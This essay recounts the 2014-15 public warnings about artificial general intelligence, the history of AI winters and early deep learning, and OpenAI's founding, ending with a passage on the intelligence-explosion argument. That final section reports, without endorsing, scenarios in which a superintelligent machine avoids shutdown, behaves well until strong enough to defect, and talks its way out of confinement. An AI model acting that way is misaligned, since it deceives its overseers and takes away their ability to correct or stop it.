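# The 2014 warnings about artificial general intelligence and the history of AI winters

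## What AGI and AI winter mean, and where AI stood in 2014

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computer science that tries to make machines do things that people need intelligence to do, such as recognising objects, using language or planning. In 2014 and early 2015, several well-known people, including the physicist Stephen Hawking, the entrepreneur Elon Musk and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, publicly warned that machines might exceed human intelligence and escape human control. Many AI researchers answered that such machines were a long way off. Some also complained that exaggerated claims had caused their field to lose its funding before, in collapses known as AI winters.

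### The terms

Narrow AI means a system built for one task or a small family of tasks. A chess program is narrow however well it plays, since it cannot read a letter or plan a journey. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means a machine able to do roughly the whole range of intellectual work that people do. There is no agreed standard for how many kinds of work the machine must manage, or how well, so two people who disagree about when AGI will come may have different machines in mind. Superintelligence means an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in nearly every field. Beating people at one task, as pocket calculators have long done at arithmetic, is not a sign of superintelligence.

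An AI winter is a period when funding for AI and interest in it fall sharply after disappointed expectations. A panel at a 1984 conference made the term known. An AI boom is a period when both rise fast. Research does not necessarily stall during a winter, since scientists can still make discoveries and laboratories can lose grants for reasons that have little to do with their results. A winter is therefore decent evidence that someone promised too much too soon, but much weaker evidence about what machines can ever do.

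Judging the statements of 2014 requires distinguishing warnings from forecasts. A warning is a claim that something could cause great harm, and it need not include a date. A forecast includes a date, a period or a probability, so that later readers can check it. If an engineer warns that a dam could fail and drown a town, she isn't proved wrong because the dam is still standing ten years later. If she forecasts that it will fail within five years and it is still standing in the sixth, she was wrong. Probabilities are harder to check. A one-in-ten chance of failure within five years is compatible with a standing dam, and only a long run of such forecasts would show whether the engineer's odds are any good. AGI forecasts can't be tested this way because there is no long run of cases. In speech, words such as "soon" and "urgent" also suggest a date without stating one, so a listener can infer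 a timetable that the speaker never gave.

### Rules and learned connections

Symbolic AI manipulates symbols using explicit rules that people write. In a medical program, for example, a programmer stores facts as statements (the patient has a fever; the patient has a stiff neck) and medical knowledge as conditionals (if there is fever and a stiff neck, suspect meningitis). The program looks for a rule whose conditions match the stored facts, adds the rule's conclusion to those facts, and repeats until it reaches an answer or nothing more follows. Game and planning programs in this tradition search through the moves the rules allow, and the possible replies to each, for a sequence that ends well. A person can afterwards trace why the program reached its conclusion. But people have to put everything the program needs into rules, and nobody knows how to write the rules for a task like telling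 a cat from a dog in a photograph.

A neural network, which contains no such rules, is a system of simple units, usually arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by the strengths of its connections, adds up the results and passes a number on. To classify a photograph, the network takes in its brightness values and produces a score for each possible label. At first the connection strengths are random, so the scores are useless. During training, the computer feeds in a labelled photograph and measures how far the scores are from the right label. It then uses a method called backpropagation to calculate how a small change in each connection would alter the error, and adjusts all the connections slightly to reduce it. The computer repeats this process millions of times. Programmers don't specify what an ear looks like, but if ears help to separate cats from dogs, some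 units come to respond to them. Training requires many examples and a lot of computing power, and it produces millions of numbers from which it is hard to tell why the network favours a particular label.

### From Watson to the Atari player

By 2014, the best-known AI system was probably Watson, IBM's question-answering machine. In February 2011 it played the American television quiz *Jeopardy!* against Ken Jennings and Brad Rutter, two of the show's most successful contestants, and won by a wide margin. For each clue, Watson generated many candidate answers from a large store of text, scored each against many kinds of evidence, and buzzed only when the confidence score of the best one was high enough. It also answered "Toronto" to a clue in the category of US cities, a mistake hardly any human contestant would make.

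Later that year Apple put Siri, an assistant that takes spoken requests, on the iPhone. Siri could set an alarm or send a message, but it often fell back on a web search when a request was outside the tasks its designers had planned for. Google had disclosed in 2010 that it was testing self-driving cars on public roads in California, with a person behind the wheel ready to take over. The cars relied on detailed maps that engineers had prepared in advance, and in 2014 they were still prototypes that could not handle snow or heavy rain.

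Among researchers a contest in labelling photographs did more to change opinion. ImageNet is a collection of many millions of images that people have labelled by hand, and from 2010 its organisers ran a yearly competition on a part of it: about 1.2 million training images in 1,000 categories. A program could name five categories for each test image, and it erred if the correct one was not among the five. According to the organisers' own account, *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014), the winning error was 28.2% in 2010 and 25.8% in 2011, both times with visual features that researchers had designed by hand. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto entered a neural network and brought the error down to 16.4%. The runner-up, with older methods, had 26.2%. (Many accounts give 15.3% for the Toronto network, which is the figure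 for a version that the team trained on extra images.)

The network, now usually called AlexNet, had eight layers of learned connections and 60 million adjustable numbers, and the team trained it in five to six days on two graphics chips of a kind sold for computer games. In a prologue they later added to their paper, *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, the three recall that their colleagues had expected little of this. Most vision researchers believed that a vision system had to be designed by hand by someone who understood the task. The leading conference had rejected a paper by Yann LeCun, another neural-network researcher, partly because a network that learns everything from examples gave no insight into how to design a vision system. Networks with many layers had also disappointed their advocates in the 1980s. The Toronto team argues that the idea was sound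 but needed far more labelled data and computing power than anyone then had. The team is explaining its own success, but its rivals' choices support the explanation, since the vast majority of entries in 2013 used networks of the same type. The winning error fell to 11.7% that year and to 6.7% in 2014.

The organisers tried to measure how close 6.7% was to human performance. One person practised on 500 images, then labelled 1,500 test images with an error of 5.1%, against 6.8% for the best network of 2014 on the same images. A second person, who had practised on only 100 images, had an error of 12.0% on a smaller set, about twice the network's rate. The well-known human standard of "about 5%" therefore rests on one well-practised person and is less reliable than its fame suggests. The next year's winner reached 3.57%, which *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) gives as the first result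 to beat that standard.

The network and the human labellers had nearly the same error rates, but they made different kinds of mistakes. Roughly a fifth of the network's errors involved objects that were very small or thin in the picture, such as an ant on a flower stem, and the first labeller made no errors of that kind. The network also had trouble with photographs with colour filters, drawings, statues and plush toys. People were worse at telling apart the dataset's more than 120 breeds of dog, and they sometimes forgot that a category existed. These differences show, better than the error rates do, that the network had learned something different from what a child learns.

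DeepMind, a small London company, went after a task in which nobody supplies the right answers. Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013), in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, described a neural network that learned to play games for the Atari 2600, a home console popular around 1980, from the picture on the screen and the score. Their method, reinforcement learning, adjusts a program's behaviour by reward. The network estimates a quantity Q for each joystick action: the total of future points to expect after taking that action and then playing as well as possible. For the best possible play these values satisfy an equation,

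Q(s, a) = expected value of [ r + γ · max Q(s′, a′) ],

where s is the present situation, a the action, r the immediate reward and s′ the situation that follows. The maximum is over the actions a′ available there, and γ is a discount that makes distant points count for less. In words, an action is worth what it earns at once plus the discounted worth of the best next action. The program plays, compares its estimate for a move with what the right-hand side gives after the move, and adjusts the connections to shrink the gap. It began with entirely random moves and ended training with one random move in ten, so that it kept trying things. It also stored its last million experiences and learned from random samples of them, because successive screens resemble each other too much to be good training material on their own.

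DeepMind tested the same design on seven games. Each human score below is the median an expert player reached after about two hours of playing that game.

| Game | Random play | DeepMind's network | Human expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 1.2 | 168 | 31 |
| Enduro | 0 | 470 | 368 |
| Pong | −20.4 | 20 | −3 |
| Beam Rider | 354 | 4,092 | 7,456 |
| Q\*bert | 157 | 1,952 | 18,900 |
| Seaquest | 110 | 1,705 | 28,010 |
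| Space Invaders | 179 | 581 | 3,690 |

The network beat the expert on three games. Mnih and colleagues called its play on Beam Rider close to human, though it scored only a little over half as much as the expert. It was far behind on the last three games, which they attributed to the need for a strategy that extends over a long time. The network also learned slowly. It trained on 10 million frames of play, while the expert's two hours at the console's 60 frames a second come to about 430,000.

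Other Atari games were even harder. Hosu and Rebedea (2016), in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning and Human Checkpoint Replay*, picked out Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where points are so rare that a program exploring by random moves seldom finds any. To address this, they started the program from positions that human players had already reached. According to *Learning to Play* (2026), no system did well on a standard set of 57 games until 2020.

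Researchers had some reason to be cautious about learning by reward. About twenty years earlier, a program called TD-Gammon had learned backgammon by playing against itself and reached a superhuman level. Attempts to apply its method to chess, Go and draughts went badly enough that many concluded backgammon was a special case. The Atari result was interesting mainly because one design, almost unchanged, worked on several different games. But DeepMind trained a new network for each game, so a network that had mastered Breakout could not play Pong.

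### Google buys DeepMind

In January 2014, about a month after the Atari paper appeared, Google bought DeepMind for an undisclosed price. AFP's report, *Google buys artificial intelligence firm DeepMind* (2014), put the price at between $400 million and $500 million, while *Google Beat Facebook for DeepMind, Creates Ethics Board* (Efrati, 2014) put it at more than $500 million. On its one-page website, DeepMind described its business as building "powerful general-purpose learning algorithms". CBS News' *Google buys artificial intelligence startup DeepMind* reported that Google and other technology giants were anxious to develop "systems that work like the human brain". DeepMind's best-known published result was then the table of seven Atari games.

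Efrati also reported, citing two people familiar with the deal, that Google had agreed to set up an ethics board to prevent abuse of the technology. Three years later the Guardian published an article headlined *Whatever happened to the DeepMind AI ethics board Google promised?* The word "abuse" describes people misusing a working tool at least as naturally as machines escaping control, so the board is not clear evidence of the fears that became public later in 2014, even though Musk had been an investor in DeepMind.

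### What the record of 2014 supported

By the definitions above, all of these systems were narrow. Watson could answer questions and AlexNet could recognise objects in photographs, but neither could do the other's task. People chose each task and defined success, whether by labelling images or by giving the program a game with a score. None of the systems could take up an unfamiliar job and work out what doing it well would mean, as people ordinarily do in most jobs. A researcher in 2014 therefore had good grounds for thinking AGI was distant.

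On the other side, much the same learning procedure now worked on photographs, speech and video games, fields that had each needed their own specialists and hand-made features. It also improved with more computing power and data, both of which were growing anyway. The AlexNet team wrote that their experiments suggested they could get better results "simply by waiting for faster GPUs and bigger datasets to become available" (GPUs are graphics chips). Nobody knew how far the improvement would go, so it was reasonable both to worry about where it led, even without a date in mind, and to suspect that the promises would fail again, as they had in the 1980s.

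The dispute that followed is partly about whether the 2014 warnings were forecasts of imminent AGI or statements about a danger with no specified date. It is also about whether the field's history of failed promises shows that such expectations are mistaken.

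## Who gave the warnings, what they said and how the concern spread

The earliest of the widely read warnings was an article prompted by the film *Transcendence*, in which Johnny Depp plays a scientist who becomes a superintelligent computer. Stephen Hawking wrote it in the spring of 2014, while the film was in cinemas, with Stuart Russell, a professor of computer science at the University of California, Berkeley, and two physicists at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek. A version was online in April, when Wei quoted it in his blog post *We should take Skynet seriously*, and the British newspaper *The Independent* published the article on 1 May.

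Hawking, Russell and two colleagues (2014) wrote that success in creating AI would be the biggest event in human history and might also be the last. Their most immediate worry was weapons that choose their own targets, followed by an economy that AI could make both much richer and much more disrupted. Further ahead, they saw no physical law against machines that compute better than brains do, and they thought such machines might repeatedly improve their own design. They argued that the effect of AI depends in the short term on who controls it and in the long term on "whether it can be controlled at all".

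The article doesn't say when any of this would happen, but it mentions "decades" twice. It says that self-driving cars and Watson will probably pale beside what the coming decades will bring, and it compares humanity to people who have been told that aliens will arrive "in a few decades" and have done nothing to prepare. Although this is only a comparison, a reader could easily infer a timetable from it. The four end with a modest request for more research on how to get the benefits of AI and avoid the risks, and they do not ask anyone to stop building it.

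### Musk's statements

Elon Musk, who ran the car maker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX, joined in on 3 August 2014 with two messages on Twitter. Pasick (2014), in *Elon Musk Says Robots Could Be More Dangerous Than Nukes*, reproduced both. One recommended Nick Bostrom's new book *Superintelligence* and called AI "potentially more dangerous than nukes". In the other Musk hoped that people were not just the "biological boot loader for digital superintelligence", and added that this was increasingly probable. (A boot loader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the main system.)

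Musk went further on 24 October, at a symposium at MIT. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge (CSER) gives the fullest quotation, in which he said that if he had to guess at our "biggest existential threat", it was probably AI. An existential threat is one that could wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. He compared AI developers to the man in the stories who is sure that his pentagram and holy water will control the demon he has summoned. He also said he was increasingly inclined to want regulatory oversight, perhaps both national and international. *Elon Musk warns artificial intelligence is like 'summoning the demon'* (Kedmey, 2014) reported that remark in one sentence near the end, well after the demon comparison. Musk again gave no date.

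Three weeks later, in mid-November, a comment under Musk's name giving a time frame for the danger appeared on Edge, a website where scientists and writers discuss each other's essays. According to SlashGear's *Elon Musk's Private Warning On AI*, Musk wrote that nobody without direct exposure to groups like DeepMind could have any idea how fast artificial general intelligence was progressing. "The risk of something seriously dangerous happening is in the five year timeframe", he wrote, or "10 years at most." The comment soon disappeared, but a reader had saved an image of it. International Business Times' *Elon Musk Warns of 'Seriously Dangerous' Artificial Intelligence in 5 Years* reported that Musk's representatives confirmed the comment was genuine and said he had meant it as a private email to Edge's founder, John Brockman.

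This forecast is hard to check because Musk did not say what would count as "something seriously dangerous", and saying there is a risk of an event within five years is not quite the same as predicting that it will happen. In *Musk on AGI Timeframes*, a discussion on the web forum LessWrong, one participant pointed out that the phrase covers a wide range of disasters well short of a hostile superintelligence. Another thought that bots taking a tenth of all jobs, with unrest to follow, would be enough to make Musk right. But in the same comment as the forecast, Musk said that he did not mean narrow AI and wrote of companies trying to stop "digital superintelligences" from escaping into the internet, so the natural reading is something close to AGI by 2024.

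Less than two months later, Musk sounded calmer. TheBlaze (2015) reported that he said in a Reddit question-and-answer session in January 2015, "The timeframe is not immediate, but we should be concerned." He asked for much more work on AI safety. Perhaps he had changed his mind, or he spoke more carefully when he knew the public was listening.

### Hawking, Gates and Wozniak

Hawking made his best-known statement on the subject in an interview the BBC broadcast on 2 December 2014. He had motor neurone disease and spoke through a computer, and the BBC asked him about his new system from Intel and the keyboard company SwiftKey, which learned to suggest his next words. He said that such primitive AI had been very useful, then added, "The development of full artificial intelligence could spell the end of the human race." According to the BBC's *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could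 end mankind*, he expected a full AI to redesign itself at an ever-increasing rate, while slow biological evolution held people back.

He gave no date and called for no action. The only timescale in the BBC's report came from Rollo Carpenter, the creator of the chatbot Cleverbot, whom it presented as more hopeful. Carpenter thought full AI was a long way off but would come in the next few decades, and he believed people would stay in charge of it for "a decently long time".

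Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, gave his view on 28 January 2015, also on Reddit, where a user had asked how much of an existential threat machine superintelligence would be. Quartz's *Bill Gates joins Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking* prints his answer. He said that machines would first do many jobs without being superintelligent, which should be good if people manage it well, and that "a few decades after that" they would be intelligent enough to be a concern. He did not say when those decades would start, so his answer does not point to a particular year. He agreed with Musk "and some others" and did not understand why some people were unconcerned. Engadget's *Bill Gates doesn't get why we're not worried about super intelligent AI* (2015) quotes him from an interview the week before as saying he was not trying to "stop things or slow things down".

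Steve Wozniak, the engineer who co-founded Apple, was the most certain of them all, but also the least consistent. In March 2015 he told the *Australian Financial Review*, "Computers are going to take over from humans, no question" (Entis 2015, *The Future of AI Is 'Scary and Very Bad for People'*). Tegmark (2015), in *Wozniak concerned about AI*, noted with approval that Wozniak had long dismissed the idea that machines might overtake people within decades, but had reconsidered because of recent progress. A few months later Wozniak told a technology forum that the takeover would be pleasant, since machines cleverer than us would realise that they need us, and people would be like well-kept family pets (International Business Times, *Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak*). Because he changed his mind so easily, his statement is evidence of very little beyond how far the idea had spread by 2015.

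### Those who did give dates

Some people had long been predicting the year when machines would match human intelligence, and they were generally less frightened than those who gave the warnings. The inventor and writer Ray Kurzweil, who joined Google in 2012, had predicted since the late 1990s that it would happen by 2029. He looked forward to it, and he responded to Hawking's and Musk's warnings with an essay in which he told readers not to fear AI. Wozniak took his expectation from Kurzweil but feared what would follow.

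Shane Legg, one of DeepMind's founders, gave explicit forecasts. In a 2011 interview on LessWrong, he put the chance of human-level machine intelligence at 10% by 2018, 50% by 2028 and 90% by 2050. He did not campaign in the press as Musk did, but in the same interview he ranked AI as the greatest risk of the century, just ahead of an engineered disease. One participant in the LessWrong discussion of the Edge comment wondered whether Musk had got his timetable from Legg. Musk was an investor in DeepMind and could have heard it from him, but nothing in the thread confirms this.

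Not everyone who expected AGI soon feared it. In the same thread, a man working on his own AGI project hoped for better-than-human performance by 2018 and called the dangers "pseudo-scientific fears".

| Who and when | Where | Claim | Date given | What they asked for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hawking, Russell, Tegmark, Wilczek, April–May 2014 | *The Independent* and an earlier online version | Creating AI could be the last event in human history | None | More research on the risks |
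| Musk, 3 August 2014 | Twitter | Potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons | None | Great care |
| Musk, 24 October 2014 | MIT | Probably the biggest existential threat | None | Regulatory oversight |
| Musk, November 2014 | Edge (deleted) | Risk of something seriously dangerous | Five years, "10 years at most" | Nothing |
| Hawking, 2 December 2014 | BBC | Full AI could end the human race | None | Nothing |
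| Musk, January 2015 | Reddit | People should be concerned | "Not immediate" | More safety work |
| Gates, 28 January 2015 | Reddit | Superintelligence will become a concern | A few decades after machines take over many jobs | Good management of the change |
| Wozniak, March 2015 | *Australian Financial Review* | Computers will take over | None | Nothing |
| Legg, 2011 | LessWrong | Human-level AI is likely, and the top risk of the century | 50% by 2028 | – |
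| Kurzweil, from the late 1990s | Books and essays | Machines will match people, to their benefit | 2029 | – |

Only one of the eight warnings from 2014 and 2015 includes a number of years, and its author had not meant to publish it. The other seven are warnings rather than forecasts, so the passing of a particular year cannot prove them wrong. That makes them safer for the speaker but less useful to anyone deciding how much to do about the problem now.

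### Whether fame in another field counts

Most of the people on this list had never built an AI system, which is an obvious complaint about it. Hawking worked on black holes and quantum gravity, Wilczek had won a Nobel Prize for work on the strong nuclear force, and Musk and Gates ran companies. A participant in the LessWrong thread argued that AI was not Musk's field, and that watching demonstrations or talking to chief executives did not make him an expert. Another, who said he had a technical background in AI, thought the field faced massive hurdles that it would not clear in five or ten years.

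The complaint is right about dates. Skill in physics doesn't help someone predict how fast another research field will move. Musk's claim to inside knowledge through DeepMind deserves a little weight, but investors tend to hear mainly about successes. Readers had good reason to discount the five-year figure.

The complaint has less force against the claim that machines more capable than people might be hard to control, because that claim rests on an argument anyone can examine, whoever makes it. The complaint is also wrong about who was worried. Russell is co-author of *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, for years the standard university textbook on the subject, and he signed the first of these statements. He also contributed a comment to the Edge discussion from which Musk's had vanished. Legg ran research at the laboratory Musk was pointing to. Newspapers put Hawking in the headline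 because readers had heard of him, and Russell, the only AI specialist among the four people who signed the article, went almost unnoticed. His signature shows that someone who knew the technology well could hold this view, but it is not evidence that most of his colleagues did.

### Four institutes and a book

The ideas had been around for over a decade before any of these people raised them in the newspapers. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught writer on AI, founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley in 2000, under another name. Bostrom started the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005. CSER followed at Cambridge in 2012, and in 2014 Tegmark and others set up the Future of Life Institute near Boston. All four were small. Hawking and his co-authors listed them as almost the only places that did serious research on the question, and the Future of Humanity Institute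 soon quoted that sentence on its website.

The same names recur on these institutes' boards. Moss (2014), in a notice for Cambridge's philosophy faculty, pointed out that Hawking, Tegmark and Russell all sat on CSER's advisory board. Musk joined it some months before his MIT talk. CSER's *Elon Musk warns of dangers from artificial intelligence* (2014) mentions that Bostrom was a member too. The biographical note under the *Independent* article lists the authors' professorships, prizes and books but leaves out that three of them advised one of the institutes the article praised and that one had helped to found another. This was not improper, since people who think a problem is neglected will naturally help those who work on it. But Hawking, Russell and Musk moved in one small circle and had read much the same things, so their agreement was closer to one piece of evidence than to three separate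 ones.

Outsiders could read the circle's ideas in Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, which sets out at length how a machine might come to exceed human intelligence and why its makers might then be unable to control it. Musk recommended the book in a tweet a month before its American publication on 1 September, according to East Idaho News' *What Elon Musk Says Could Be More Dangerous Than Nuclear Weapons* (2014). The Christian Science Monitor's *Will the machines take over* reported that he also recommended *Our Final Invention*, a book on the same theme by the journalist James Barrat. When Gates agreed with Musk in January, The Fiscal Times (2015) traced their concerns back to Bostrom, and at a conference in China that March Gates recommended *Superintelligence* himself. ITPro's *Wozniak* quotes Wozniak citing Hawking and Musk rather than Bostrom.

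### What the newspapers did with it

Reporters tended to make the warnings more vivid and definite. Musk's tweets do not mention robots, but the headline on Pasick's article does. The news agency AFP, in a report on the BBC interview that appeared on Rappler, compared Hawking's scenario to the *Terminator* films, although the passages it quoted from him do not mention them. The most dramatic headline came from the *Daily Mail*, which turned the Edge comment into a claim that robots could kill us all in "FIVE YEARS". That comment was the only statement with a number in it, and its author had tried to withdraw it. The comedian Stephen Colbert made fun of Musk on television.

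One can partly measure whether all this changed what the public heard about AI. For *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, Fast and Horvitz (2016) searched everything *The New York Times* had published from January 1986 to mid-2016, more than 3 million articles, and found a little over 8,000 paragraphs containing "artificial intelligence", "AI" or "robot". Three paid workers on a crowdsourcing website rated each paragraph on two five-point scales, one for how relevant it was to AI and one for how optimistic or pessimistic it was. They also marked which hopes and fears from a list it expressed. One of the fears was that people would lose control of powerful AI systems.

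Coverage of AI fell after 1987, when the field's funding was collapsing, and reached its low point in 1995. It rose steeply from late 2009. Throughout the thirty years there were roughly two to three times as many optimistic articles as pessimistic ones, and both kinds increased in the recent surge. The share of AI articles expressing a fear of losing control was more than three times as high in the most recent years as in the 1980s. Complaints that the field was making too little progress peaked in 1988 and then declined, apart from a small rise towards the end. Many of the later articles in this category looked back at the old disappointments.

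The rise in concern began about five years before Hawking and Musk spoke. This was soon after a front-page article on a meeting of AI researchers at Asilomar in California, where they had discussed whether to limit research that might lead to a loss of human control. Horvitz, a Microsoft researcher, had co-chaired the Asilomar study. Hawking and Musk therefore joined a trend that AI researchers had helped to start. They very likely strengthened it, since Fast and Horvitz quote a 2015 article explaining why "people like Mr. Musk and Mr. Hawking" worry, and "doomsday" is among the keywords that distinguish the AI coverage of 2010 to 2015. But yearly totals cannot separate Hawking and Musk's effect from that of technical advances in the same years.

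The result on loss of control also rests on only 231 mentions in thirty years. Fast and Horvitz counted a mention if just one of three workers had ticked the box. When they checked this rule against their own reading of paragraphs on military uses of AI, about 19% of the single-vote labels were wrong. At that rate, about 44 of the 231 mentions would be mistakes. But a steady error rate should not by itself produce a threefold rise, so the trend is probably real, though its exact size is uncertain.

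To see whether the newspaper was typical, Fast and Horvitz trained a program on the labelled paragraphs and ran it on every Reddit post from 2010 to 2015 that contained "artificial intelligence". Concern about loss of control became more common there too. They checked 100 of the posts by hand and found the program's labels were right about 80% of the time. Reddit users don't represent the general public either, but the pattern is not limited to one newspaper's editors.

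### Puerto Rico, an open letter and ten million dollars

In early January 2015 the Future of Life Institute held a closed meeting of several dozen people at a hotel in Puerto Rico. They included the institutes' staff and Musk, as well as university and company researchers who were building AI. An open letter came out of the meeting a few days later. It described the potential benefits of AI as huge and called for more research on making AI systems reliable and beneficial, so that they do what people want. Russell, Tegmark and Daniel Dewey, a researcher at Bostrom's institute, supplied a longer list of suggested topics, from the effects of AI on jobs to ways to keep control of a running system. Hawking and Musk signed the letter, and so did DeepMind's founders and Peter Norvig, Google's director of research and Russell's co-author on the textbook.

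The letter does not mention demons or the end of the human race, and it gives no dates. This is surely part of the reason so many AI researchers could sign it. Somebody who thought AGI was a century away could still want more reliable software, and could say so without conceding anything. The long list of signatures is therefore good evidence that researchers had come to regard safety as a respectable subject, but not that they shared Musk's fears.

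Musk then gave the Future of Life Institute $10 million for research grants. In July the institute announced the first awards, about $7 million for 37 teams, partly funded by the Open Philanthropy Project. The sum was far smaller than what Google had paid for DeepMind, but it was large for a subject that had depended on a few small charities. University researchers could now get grants to work on the problem.

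### OpenAI

The most expensive consequence of the warnings was OpenAI, a new AI laboratory. Musk and Sam Altman, who ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, announced it as a non-profit on 11 December 2015 with Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever and others. Musk left in 2018 and in 2024 sued Altman, Brockman and the company, saying they had betrayed its charitable purpose. The case went to trial in Oakland, California, in April 2026 and made many of the founders' private emails public.

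Musk testified that he had asked Google co-founder Larry Page what would happen if AI wiped out all humans. According to Musk, Page said this would be fine as long as AI survived, and called him a "speciesist" for caring more about people. Musk told the jury that OpenAI exists because of that insult and that he had wanted "the opposite of Google", according to the Reuters summary in Aaj TV's *Key takeaways from Musk's testimony at OpenAI trial* (2026). *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people* (Roytburg, 2026) dates the exchange to 2015. Musk also said that he had taken his fears to President Obama the same year, according to Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026).

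This is Musk's memory of private conversations more than ten years earlier, given in a lawsuit he hoped to win. OpenAI's lawyers told the jury that he was bitter about losing a struggle for power. On 18 May 2026 the jury found that Musk had sued too late. As Fortune (2026) noted, it did not rule on the merits of his complaint, so the verdict did not settle what the founders had intended. Musk said he would appeal.

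The emails are better evidence because the people involved wrote them at the time, mostly to each other. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* collects the main ones. On 25 May 2015 Altman told Musk that he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and that the answer was almost certainly no. If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI", with a non-profit to hold the technology for the world. Musk replied, "Probably worth a conversation." In court Musk said the idea had been his. Altman makes the proposal in the earliest email of the collection, though the two may well have talked before.

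By June, Altman planned to make safety "a first-class requirement" and have a board of five, including Musk and Gates, decide how to use the technology in doubtful cases. He also mentioned a letter calling for regulation, but thought the letter should wait until the laboratory existed. Musk agreed to all of it. According to Field's *All the evidence unveiled so far in Musk v. Altman*, Musk wrote in a November email that if he really believed AI was potentially the "biggest near-term existential threat", then "action should follow belief", even if his other companies got less of his time. He had no audience to impress in that email, so it is fairly strong evidence that he meant what he had said at MIT. "Near-term" also fits the Edge comment better than his reassuring line on Reddit.

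But these emails show as much fear of Google as of machines. Musk wanted to call the laboratory Freemind, in contrast to what he called DeepMind's "one-ring-to-rule-them-all approach", and a few months later he wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress". Hawking and his co-authors had separated the question of who controls AI from whether anyone can. OpenAI's founders were mainly answering the first question. They hoped to make AI safe by building it early and spreading it widely. In January 2016 Musk forwarded to his colleagues an email, with the sender's name blacked out in the published version, which warned that openness would not solve the safety problem and might increase the danger. Sutskever replied that it would make sense to become less open as they came closer to building AI. He thought sharing everything was right for the time being, partly because it helped with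 recruitment.

Brockman's draft announcement put the funding at $100 million, which Musk thought would sound hopeless next to what Google and Facebook were spending. He told Brockman to announce $1 billion and promised to cover whatever other donors did not. By OpenAI's later account, which Fortune (2024) reported, Musk gave the non-profit under $45 million in the end, while other donors together gave over $90 million.

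The emails collected in the litigation start in May 2015, so they reveal little about 2014. They do include one more forecast, this time with probabilities. In February 2016 Musk wrote to his co-founders that the chance of DeepMind "creating a deep mind" was rising every year. He thought it might not pass 50% within two or three years but would probably pass 10%. He added that it is far better to overestimate competitors than to underestimate them, so he may have exaggerated the odds to hurry his colleagues along. Sutskever, who had helped to build AlexNet and knew the technology far better, replied the same morning. He wrote that several hard problems stood between them and human-level AI, that their systems were still "doing pretty badly with language", and that nobody could build AI yet because "we lack key ideas".

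## The argument from self-improving machines to loss of control

Sutskever told Musk in 2016 that AI researchers still lacked key ideas, a comment about when human-level AI might arrive. The argument behind the warnings is about what would happen after that, and it had been in print for half a century.

I. J. Good, a British mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing, gave the first clear version of the argument. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1966) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines. Good wrote that there would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would be the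 last invention people need to make, he argued, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

Good did not intend the article, which most later writers date to 1965, as a warning. It begins, "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine." According to James Barrat's *Our Final Invention*, Good came to suspect late in life that "survival" should read "extinction". Good also thought it more likely than not that someone would build the machine in the twentieth century. He was wrong, but his argument is about what happens once the machine exists, so the missed date does not affect it.

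Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, took up Good's proviso about control in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993). He objected that such a machine would be no more a human tool than people are the tools of rabbits. He did not think confining it would work either, and asked readers to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly than they do. A prisoner could plan for five years in less than three minutes of the masters' time, and could surely come up with "helpful advice" that would also set him free. Vinge did not trust rules built into the machine's mind. He argued that rules strict enough to be safe would make the machine less capable, and that competition would then favour machines without them. He said he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence came before 2005 or after 2030.

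Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) added a theory of such a machine's goals. The combined argument has six steps, and someone who rejects the premise of any one of them need not accept the steps that follow.

| Step | Premise it needs |
|---|---|
| People build a machine that is better than they are at designing AI | Thinking at that level doesn't depend on something only a brain can have |
| The machine and its successors improve quickly | Each improvement doesn't make the next one too much harder |
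| They gain power over events | Better thinking can overcome most practical obstacles |
| Their goals conflict with human ones | Intelligence and goals can vary independently, and good goals are hard to install |
| They gather resources and avoid shutdown | They plan ahead to achieve their goals |
| Their makers notice too late | A machine can behave well until it is strong enough not to need to |

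None of these premises contains a date. Bostrom says in his preface that his argument doesn't depend on AI being close to a breakthrough, and it would work just as well for a machine built in 2100. The date does affect how much anyone should do about the problem now. Someone who accepts all six steps but expects AGI in a century could reasonably leave most of the work to future researchers, who will know more.

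### How fast machines could improve

Bostrom expressed the second step as a relation:

rate of improvement in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance.

Optimisation power is the skilled effort that goes into improving the system. Recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. At first, people supply nearly all the effort. Later, the system may supply most of it, and from then on each gain in its intelligence also increases the effort available for the next.

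Whether this leads to an explosion depends on how recalcitrance changes as intelligence rises. Let intelligence I start at 1, let optimisation power equal I, and let k be two years. If recalcitrance stays at k, then dI/dt = I/2 and I = e^(t/2), so intelligence grows exponentially, doubling about every 1.4 years. If recalcitrance is kI, a machine twice as intelligent is also twice as hard to improve, so the two effects cancel and intelligence rises by a steady 0.5 a year. If recalcitrance is k/I, the machine gets easier to improve as it gets smarter. Then dI/dt = I²/2 and I = 1/(1 − t/2), which grows without bound as t approaches two years.

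| Recalcitrance | I after 1 year | After 1.9 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| k (constant) | 1.65 | 2.6 | 148 |
| kI (rising) | 1.5 | 1.95 | 6 |
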